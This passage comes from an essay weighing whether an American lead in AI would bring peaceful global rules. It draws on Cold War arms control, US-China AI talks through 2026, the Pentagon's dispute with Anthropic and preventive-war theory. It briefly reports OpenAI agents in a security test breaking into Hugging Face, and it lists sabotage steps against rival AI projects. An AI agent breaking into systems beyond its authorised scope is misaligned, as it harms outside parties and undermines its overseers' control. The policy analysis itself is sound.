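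After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies, helped by satellite photographs, cut their estimate of Soviet launchers for such missiles to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. By the usual estimates, the United States also had about 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, while the Soviet Union had about 4,000. Kennedy therefore negotiated from a large lead, but that lead would not have saved American cities in a war.

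The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, and inspection was the main obstacle. The Americans insisted on it, but their lead in nuclear weapons made the Soviet Union less willing to agree. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, attributes the Soviet resistance to fear that inspectors would discover how much weaker the Soviet arsenal was.

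The dispute was mainly about underground tests, which are difficult to tell from earthquakes. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven automatic seismic stations and seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three stations, according to an official history of the US arms control agency at the LBJ Library (2025). That summer the three governments left out underground tests and agreed on the rest in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect cheating. The treaty dealt with the fallout that frightened the public, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop new weapons through underground tests.

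The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is better evidence for premise 3, because the strongest powers wrote a rule for the rest of the world and most countries accepted it. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

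But the United States could not have done this alone. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Even then, France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

### Bombs in space

On 9 July 1962, nine weeks before Kennedy spoke at Rice, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, was meant to show whether such explosions could stop enemy missiles and satellites. It put out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii, 900 miles away, and its radiation damaged at least six satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. The Soviet Union carried out four smaller nuclear tests in space in 1961 and 1962. One started a fire that burned down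 a power station in Kazakhstan.

Kennedy could therefore hardly claim that American leadership was already keeping space peaceful. Less than a month after Starfish Prime, he asked officials which of the remaining tests they could drop, because he worried that radiation would endanger astronauts and the Moon programme. He also had a practical reason to want a rule, since the United States owned most of the satellites in orbit and had the most to lose if either country spread radiation there.

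A ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit was easier in one respect, because neither country had much use for them there. A bomb on a satellite would be more expensive and less accurate than one on a missile. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said a week before the Rice speech that putting bombs in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy", and that the United States had no programme to do so.

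Canada surprised the Americans in 1962 by proposing a separate ban on bombs in orbit. A committee of US officials at first opposed it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether each side could simply declare that it would keep bombs out of orbit and watch the other with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could then develop orbital weapons in secret, but Kennedy overruled them on 2 October. When his officials approached the Soviet government two weeks later, it demanded that the United States also give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

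A year later the Soviet position had changed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, told his Soviet counterpart that Washington would not insist on inspection, and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, soon publicly proposed a ban. Kennedy accepted the proposal at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. In the same speech he repeated his offer of a joint expedition to the Moon, asking why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition" (JFK Library). *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported from New York that Gromyko called the speech "very good". But the Soviet government did not take up the Moon offer. Kennedy died two months later, and Congress forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing unless Congress consented.

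The ban on bombs in orbit was more successful. Mexico, which had already drafted a treaty, proposed the resolution *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 17 October. It called on all countries not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The resolution was not legally binding, and American officials had decided beforehand to keep the option of reopening the question of verification or withdrawing (State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*).

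President Lyndon Johnson proposed a binding treaty in May 1966, three months after an unmanned Soviet craft made the first soft landing on the Moon. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80% of the terms when negotiations began in Geneva that July. The Americans wanted unlimited access to any Soviet base on the Moon, and the Soviet negotiators wanted tracking stations in any country that hosted American ones. Each side gave way on its demand. The Outer Space Treaty, which they signed in January 1967, made the 1963 ban binding. It also forbade military bases on the Moon and national claims to territory in space.

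The Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or give anyone the right to inspect a satellite. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could carry a bomb part of the way round the Earth and approach the United States from the south. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, decided that this did not break the treaty because the missile did not complete an orbit. The historian Walter McDougall thought the treaty was "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space, while another historian, Hal Brands, credits it with helping to make later arms control possible. Buono takes a middle view, finding that no country has broken the treaty's nuclear article but that the treaty did little to slow other weapons.

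### Why the two powers agreed

| Talks | American position | Result | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only country with the bomb | No agreement | An international authority would own the material |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | About seven times as many warheads | Ban on all but underground tests | Its own instruments |
| Bombs in orbit, 1963 and 1967 | Ahead in satellites; behind in manned flight in 1963 | UN resolution, then a treaty | Poorly, with its own instruments |
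| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | About three times as many warheads | Treaty with most countries | International inspectors in countries without the bomb |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | Behind | No agreement | Poorly |

One argument for American leadership is that it gave Washington the confidence to bargain. The best evidence for this is the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, because according to Buono, American officials would not accept limits on a weapon in which they trailed. But a ban would also have been nearly impossible to check, since almost any missile could be adapted to hit a satellite, and US-Soviet relations were getting worse.

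Confidence can also make a country less willing to bargain. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan passed up a chance for deep nuclear cuts to protect his plan for missile defences in space. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no serious rival in space, and many Americans came to see space as a position from which to keep their military advantage.

An agreement also needs the consent of the country that is behind. Perhaps the most valuable concession the United States won in 1963 was that the Soviet Union stopped objecting to spy satellites. The Soviet Union accepted the American rule allowing them as it caught up, and Buono attributes this partly to the growing usefulness of its own satellites.

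Others credit rough parity and shared fear for the peaceful rules. The Digital Public Library of America's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* calls the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 the catalyst for cooperation in space. The United States led by seven to one in nuclear weapons, which is far from parity, but each country could do the other terrible damage. Fear explains the Soviet change of mind better than the American one, since Kennedy had chosen a ban without inspections two weeks before the crisis. It also explains why the test ban came in 1963, after eight years of talks, but not why the three governments left out underground tests.

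The ability to check compliance explains what the test ban covered, which was almost exactly those tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban on bombs in orbit is harder to explain this way. A senior American official admitted to the Senate in 1967 that the Soviet Union could put a few bombs in orbit without the United States knowing, but he thought so few would pose no significant threat. So countries can keep a rule they cannot check if breaking it would gain them little.

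The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after joining. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the convention as a warning, since agreements on military AI face similar verification problems.

On this evidence, fear brought the superpowers to an agreement, and its terms depended largely on what they could verify. The American lead mattered less. It probably made Kennedy more willing to risk a ban without inspections, but it didn't make the Soviet Union sign.

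Two cases can't prove much, particularly two from the same rivalry in the same years, and we can't know whether a fairer plan or a less suspicious Stalin would have changed the outcome in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, drew lessons for new technologies from the Baruch Plan but, as Hatz notes, warned about relying on a single case. Still, the two cases refute the claim that a large lead guarantees that the leader gets the rules it wants. They also cast doubt on Kennedy's "only if", because Canada and Mexico helped to shape the ban on bombs in orbit, though neither was pre-eminent.

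The historical record cannot show what Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly. Anyone who thinks he would have used it to dominate Europe can still argue that the American lead kept the peace, but that argument would be about deterrence rather than rules, which are the subject of premise 3.

### Where AI differs

Governments built the first atomic bombs and space rockets, or paid for them and controlled the results, whereas private companies build frontier AI models and sell them to the public. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to control their own companies before either could promise the other anything. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which convinced governments everywhere that the atomic bomb was dangerous. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

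An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that rival AI developers would stay close behind the leader even if the leader's security were as tight as at Los Alamos.

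It is also harder to check whether countries are following rules on AI. A bomb test in the atmosphere leaves fallout that another country can collect thousands of miles away, but a training run leaves no such trace. The same model can also write software for a bank or plan an air strike. Mauricio Baker, also in Hatz's review, is more hopeful and argues that governments could reduce the problem to one they have handled before if they monitor chips and start developing the methods now. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and counting them would not reveal a stolen or published model. A treaty limiting large training runs would be easier to check than one limiting how armies use AI.

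The biggest difference between those cases and AI may be time. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but most estimates put its lead in AI models at four to eight months. The Baruch Plan took six months to reach a vote, which settled nothing. The Outer Space Treaty took more than eight months from Johnson's proposal to the signing, although the two sides agreed on most of it at the start. At that pace, before anyone signed an AI treaty, China could match the American models that were on the market when talks began. The United States would keep its bargaining position only if its newer models stayed just as far ahead of China's.

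The Baruch Plan also weakens the case for securing a US lead of one or two years and then negotiating with China. If the rules preserved that lead, Chinese leaders would have the same reason to refuse them that Molotov had. If China were far behind, it might fear inspections of its data centres as the Soviet Union feared inspections of its arsenal. An American offer would be more credible if it also limited American companies from the start, whereas Baruch proposed no immediate limits on American bombs.

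## Is the United States using its lead to secure peace?

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it did not trust the United States, which had proposed it. Premise 4 of the leadership argument, that the United States would shape the rules for AI towards peace, also depends on other countries' trust. The American record is mixed. Since 2024 the United States has agreed with China that humans should control nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should warn each other of serious AI incidents. But the Trump administration has rejected global rules on AI and punished an American supplier that would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

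### The case for a democratic leader

Voters can remove an American government, courts can overrule it, and reporters can publish what it would rather hide. Allies also have some power to refuse to cooperate, because the United States cannot make the best chips without them. The Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable checks at home.

China's use of AI in Xinjiang is the usual example. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that the Xinjiang police used, and reported in 2019 that the system behind it flagged people as suspicious for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. A year later it analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees whom the system had flagged. An opinion article for Fox News in April 2026 cited this work, put the number of surveillance cameras in China at more than 200 million, and warned that countries that buy Chinese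 surveillance systems also import "a governing philosophy".

China also censors its models. Rules from 2023 require chatbots open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, developers should keep a bank of questions that a model ought to refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of a sample of them.

Political scientists have found that democracies almost never fight one another. But many of the same studies find that democracies fight other kinds of state about as often as anyone else does, so the finding gives no reason to expect peace between the United States and China. In early 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president and struck Iran. President Trump ordered both operations without a prior vote in Congress. His supporters would say the operations made the world safer, but the checks meant to restrain an American president had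 little chance to work.

A democracy's openness may be a better reason to want it to lead in AI than its restraint. The US government would find it harder to hide a banned weapons programme than the Soviet Union did, because American officials talk to reporters and Congress holds hearings. This makes American promises easier to check, which should matter to Beijing as well.

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who then worked for Biden and now works for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

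Six months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. China thereby joined a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022.

In the Lima statement, as in the 1963 ban on bombs in orbit, neither side gave up anything it was known to want. The statement has no inspections and does not define human control. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an officer who has ten minutes to act on a warning from software is formally in control, even if he cannot tell whether the software is right.

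### The AI incident channel

Talks resumed under Trump, with the Treasury now leading them. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main dangers, including runaway agents and hackers who work for no government, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance. He blamed OpenAI's management for a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

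Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at the end of that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except for one word. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), so the difference is a small reason to be cautious about one government's account of what the other accepted.

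As Berkowitz also points out, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government whose agents had broken into a foreign network might prefer to say nothing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on regular contact between officials could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders would.

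Chinese officials describe the September AI talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the talks a regular place and senior attention, but it also ties them to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce breaks down, either side could withhold cooperation on AI safety too.

### What came out of Shenzhen

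Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

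Reports of the meeting describe no signed document on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, who joined them that day, announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a relationship of "strategic stability".

The claim that they agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day as one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and he put it in three ways:

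- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first rule would require a person to take part in every decision, including a drone's choice of target. The third would let a general order an attack and leave the drones to choose all the targets. Armies already comply with the third rule because generals decide when to attack.

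China's official account, published by Xinhua, is vaguer. It includes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. If the agreement is real, it covers much more than the Lima statement did, but China has not publicly endorsed it as it did that statement.

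### American policy on global rules

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States would oppose, and not allow, rules that stifled it. According to the White House press pool, quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he was against "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report, says that he opposed "globalist" regulation, and Euronews, in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), also understood him to mean global rules. The reports therefore differ on whether he opposed strict rules of any kind or rules that other countries help to write.

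His administration has acted on the second view since 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed a set of principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

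Biden did more than Trump has to write international rules for AI. In 2023 his administration launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed, though China did not. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote, with China among its many co-sponsors. The United States then backed a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI. None of these texts is binding, but they are the kind of rules premise 4 predicts. The American lead was about as large under Biden as it has been under Trump, so the premise depends heavily on who is president.

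Trump's position can be defended on the grounds that a global body would give authoritarian governments a say in what American companies may build, and that its rules could be out of date before anyone ratified them. The two most powerful countries might do better to settle the dangerous questions between themselves. Trump has also made one proposal of his own. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

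But Kennedy wanted the lead so that the United States could help decide how the world used a technology. A leading country that declines to discuss common rules leaves others to set them. At the same APEC session, Xi offered to take part in regional cooperation, though with only $20 million, some of it for digital technology.

### Does a lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic expects talks with China to go best while the American lead is large. But critics such as Jeffrey Ding think the chip controls protecting that lead make China less willing to cooperate.

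The Geneva talks support the critics to some extent, since the chip controls were 19 months old by then and China used the meeting to object to them. The Shenzhen meeting is evidence against the critics. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, even though a rule limiting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect the day they met. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the rule caused fresh friction, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the two countries' improved relations. Chip controls evidently don't stop China from talking, though a warm welcome doesn't prove that it will bargain seriously about AI.

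There is little sign that the size of the lead matters either. The two governments discussed more in 2026 than they had in Geneva in 2024, though the lead had not grown. Fear is a likelier explanation, because between the two rounds of talks models became far better at hacking and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. Fear also did more than the American lead to bring about the agreements of the 1960s. In 2026, however, both leaders also wanted to keep the trade truce, so nobody can say how much the AI risks contributed.

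To use its lead as leverage, Washington would also need something to offer, and the obvious choice is chips, in return for limits that inspectors could check. But Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few of the H200s it was already allowed to buy, because it wanted to develop its own chips. If so, permission to buy them would give Washington little leverage. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested to Ng that the two countries build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. That may be sensible, but it would delay talks on AI while the models improve every few months.

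In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Jake Sullivan called rivalry a "chronic condition" of the US-China relationship that no grand bargain could cure. He wants the two countries to "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to avoid a conflict. He took roughly this approach as Biden's national security adviser, when he tightened the chip controls and opened the talks in Geneva.

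Managed competition requires less of China than a grand bargain would, because neither side has to stop trying to win. But it is best suited to a rivalry that lasts for decades. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan, largely agreed with him but thought ordinary diplomacy would help little if AI developed in the most extreme ways. Sullivan takes those possibilities seriously but finds them too "imponderable" to plan around, and would rather start with concrete dangers such as hacking. If one country came close to a decisive advantage, though, its rival would have little reason to trust guardrails that the leader could soon ignore.

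### What the Pentagon may do with AI

The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines one as a system that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

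The directive does not require a person to approve each target. An officer can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send the weapons, for how long and against what. The directive is therefore compatible with the narrowest of Bessent's three statements but probably not with the broadest. If Trump did promise Xi that humans would take part in any military decision, the Pentagon would have to change its rules.

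In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had supplied Claude on condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to give up either limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance law is out of date. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

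The Pentagon said that it intended to do neither, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carried out. This is a serious argument for anyone who believes in democratic control, because officials answer to an elected president and Amodei does not. AI companies can try to set conditions that the makers of the first atomic bombs could not. Sullivan had pointed to the reason in 2025, when he said that AI was the first technology so important to national security that the government "had very little to do with".

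On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for firms that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order in a separate case.

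This case supports both sides of the debate over premise 4. The government tried to cripple Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, for insisting on limits the government said it did not want to cross. That is a poor sign of how it would treat weaker critics, and it did not help the American lead. But Anthropic was able to refuse publicly, sue the government and win, at least initially. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing any of this, since Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work.

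### Misuse at home and against allies

Some people who want to beat China share Anthropic's worry. The Fox News article supports the race and praises Trump's investments, but argues that officials could turn systems built to compete with Beijing on Americans. It says this would happen gradually, through thousands of small decisions made for the sake of speed. It also notes that no binding federal standard sets how much human oversight an automated system needs before it makes a decision about a citizen. Congress may be slow to write one. Sullivan observed that legislators usually act on complicated subjects only after something has gone wrong, citing the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks.

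Allies also have reasons to worry beyond Biden's withdrawn chip quotas. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that tax American technology companies, several of which are allies. In January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland, though he dropped them within days. The tariff threat had nothing to do with AI, but the chip threat directly tried to use the American lead in a commercial dispute with allies. If leadership works partly because allies align with the leader, as Lyndon Johnson thought, threats like these reduce its value.

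Defenders of the leadership argument reply that the alternative is a Chinese lead. Bessent argued similarly after Shenzhen, calling American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who has to choose between the two governments has good reason to prefer the American one, given what China has done in Xinjiang.

But this reason for wanting the lead does not justify every use of it. A law against mass surveillance of Americans would not weaken the United States in its competition with China. Limits on autonomous weapons are harder, because an army that keeps a person in every decision may react more slowly than one that doesn't. The United States might therefore accept such limits only if China did the same. Bessent did not see the rivalry as an obstacle. When asked about the understanding he had described, he said that competition had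 nothing to do with it.

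## Would seeking a lead make war less likely or more likely?

Bessent's remark and premise 5 of the leadership argument both assume that the United States and China can compete in AI as hard as they like without making war more likely. Many supporters of an American lead even expect it to prevent a war. A country that is far ahead is hard to attack, but a rival that sees itself falling behind may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

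### Deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by convincing it that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good. If American AI were better at finding targets, breaking into networks and protecting American systems, China's leaders would expect to gain less from a war. Deterrence would not require China to trust the United States or sign an agreement, so it would avoid most of the difficulties of making rules.

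Suppose the US and a rival dispute something worth 100 to each of them. If the rival has a 50% chance of winning all of it and would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting, war is worth 40 to the rival on average (50 − 10). It might attack if it expected less than 40 from peace. If an American lead cuts the rival's chance of winning to 10%, war is worth nothing to it on average (10 − 10), and it will accept almost any peace.

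That keeps the peace only if the leader does not attack either. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often start when a country gets a new technology before its enemy and expects it to bring a quick, easy victory. In the example, the leader would have a 90% chance of winning, and war would be worth 80 to it. The leader probably wouldn't need to fight, because it could demand nearly everything and the rival would do better to give in. The rival therefore has good reason to fear this kind of peace.

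### Why a country might fight before it falls behind

A preventive war is one that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of such wars. Because war destroys lives and wealth, he argued, two governments should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But no world government can enforce the deal. A country that is growing stronger may sincerely promise to be moderate, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is strong enough to get more. The declining country may therefore start a war even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime.

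In the example, suppose the two countries will divide the 100 only once, after the leader has gained its lead, because it could reopen any earlier deal. The rival can fight now or wait for that settlement. The leader won't accept less than it could get by fighting later, which limits what the rival can get by waiting.

| Rival's chance of winning now | Its chance later | Cost of war to each side | Fighting now is worth | A later settlement gives it | What it does |
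|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 40 | 0 to 20 | Fights now |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 40 | 30 to 50 | May wait |
| 50% | 10% | 60 | −10 | 0 to 70 | Waits |

If the rival's chance of winning falls to 10%, a later war is worth 80 to the leader (90 − 10), so the leader will concede at most 20. The rival would rather fight now, which is worth 40 to it. If its chance falls only to 40%, the leader could concede up to 50, and waiting can be better for the rival. If each side would lose 60 from the fighting itself, as nuclear powers might, fighting now is worth −10 to the rival, and it would rather wait even if it ends up with nothing.

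If the rival fights, both countries end up worse off than if they had split the 100 equally and avoided the cost of war, but the rival had no reason to believe the split would last. On these assumptions, it is certain to prefer war when its chance of winning will fall by more percentage points than the two sides' combined costs, or more than 20 points if each side's cost is 10.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army and were willing to risk a general war before it grew further. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to take risks. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, writing that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as "a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

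*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any country develops superintelligence.

A related danger is the security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, the United States might build a data centre to find flaws in its own military software, but the same models could find flaws in China's, and Chinese officials could not tell which use was intended. Inspections and frank conversation can help because the danger comes from doubt about motives. But Fearon's kind of preventive war can happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly, so assurances of good intentions would not prevent it.

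### Size, speed and visibility

The American lead in models is probably too small to lead China to start a preventive war. Most estimates put it at four to eight months, and nothing suggests that it has cut China's chances in a war by close to 20 percentage points. A lead of one or two years, which Anthropic wants, would be more alarming, particularly if AI had begun to improve itself.

If a lead grows slowly, the two countries can adjust their bargain as they go, and the rival has time to catch up. A sudden jump gives the rival a stronger motive to attack but less time to do so. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether a slow or a fast race is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before anyone has AGI,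 when each side has to guess at the other's progress, so she would prefer a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners, and because a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's case depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in secret would combine a large shift in power with bad information about it.

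Bad information can cause a preventive war even when no shift in power is coming. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not. In their theory, the threat of war can deter a country from trying to overtake its rival if everyone can see the attempt. War becomes more likely when the rival can't tell whether the country is trying.

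AI projects are harder to monitor than uranium plants, but China may still learn more about American AI than the US government wants. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects Chinese spies to follow American projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to stop them. It also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Their scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but if they suddenly changed their minds, China would have had less time to get used to the idea and find a peaceful response.

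### The cost of war between nuclear powers

Fearon argued in the 2025 collection that AI will not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. To attack safely, a country would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that was launched.

Destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons would mean finding its submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys. Stopping the weapons from reaching their targets would be even harder, because the enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle bombs in. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

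Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so the country that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it give up its nuclear weapons.

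If he is right, China has little reason to start a war over AI, because even a large American lead would not threaten its survival. But the United States also has less to gain from the lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes the opposite, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and points out that this gives one country a reason to race and the other a reason to attack. Advocates of racing can't consistently claim both that the lead would be decisive and that China would do nothing to prevent it. They can more easily argue for a moderate lead, which would help American forces in hacking and conventional fighting without threatening China's survival.

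Fearon's reassurance has two weaknesses. First, Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so an imaginary threat to China's nuclear weapons could be as dangerous as a real one. Second, leaders usually decide whether to take a step that might lead to nuclear war, and rarely choose outright between nuclear war and peace. If nuclear war would do 60 units of harm and a blockade or act of sabotage has a 10% chance of causing it, the expected harm from that risk is only 6. Limited attacks can therefore look worthwhile when a full war does not.

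### The proposal to sabotage any bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using the threat of such limited attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that wanted America to be two generations ahead in chips, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

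They argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone. If the builder kept control of it, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and governments that expected this would not start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. They think it already exists. A rival could escalate in five steps:

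1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training of a model, steal its weights or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberattacks.
4. Bomb them.
5. Threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

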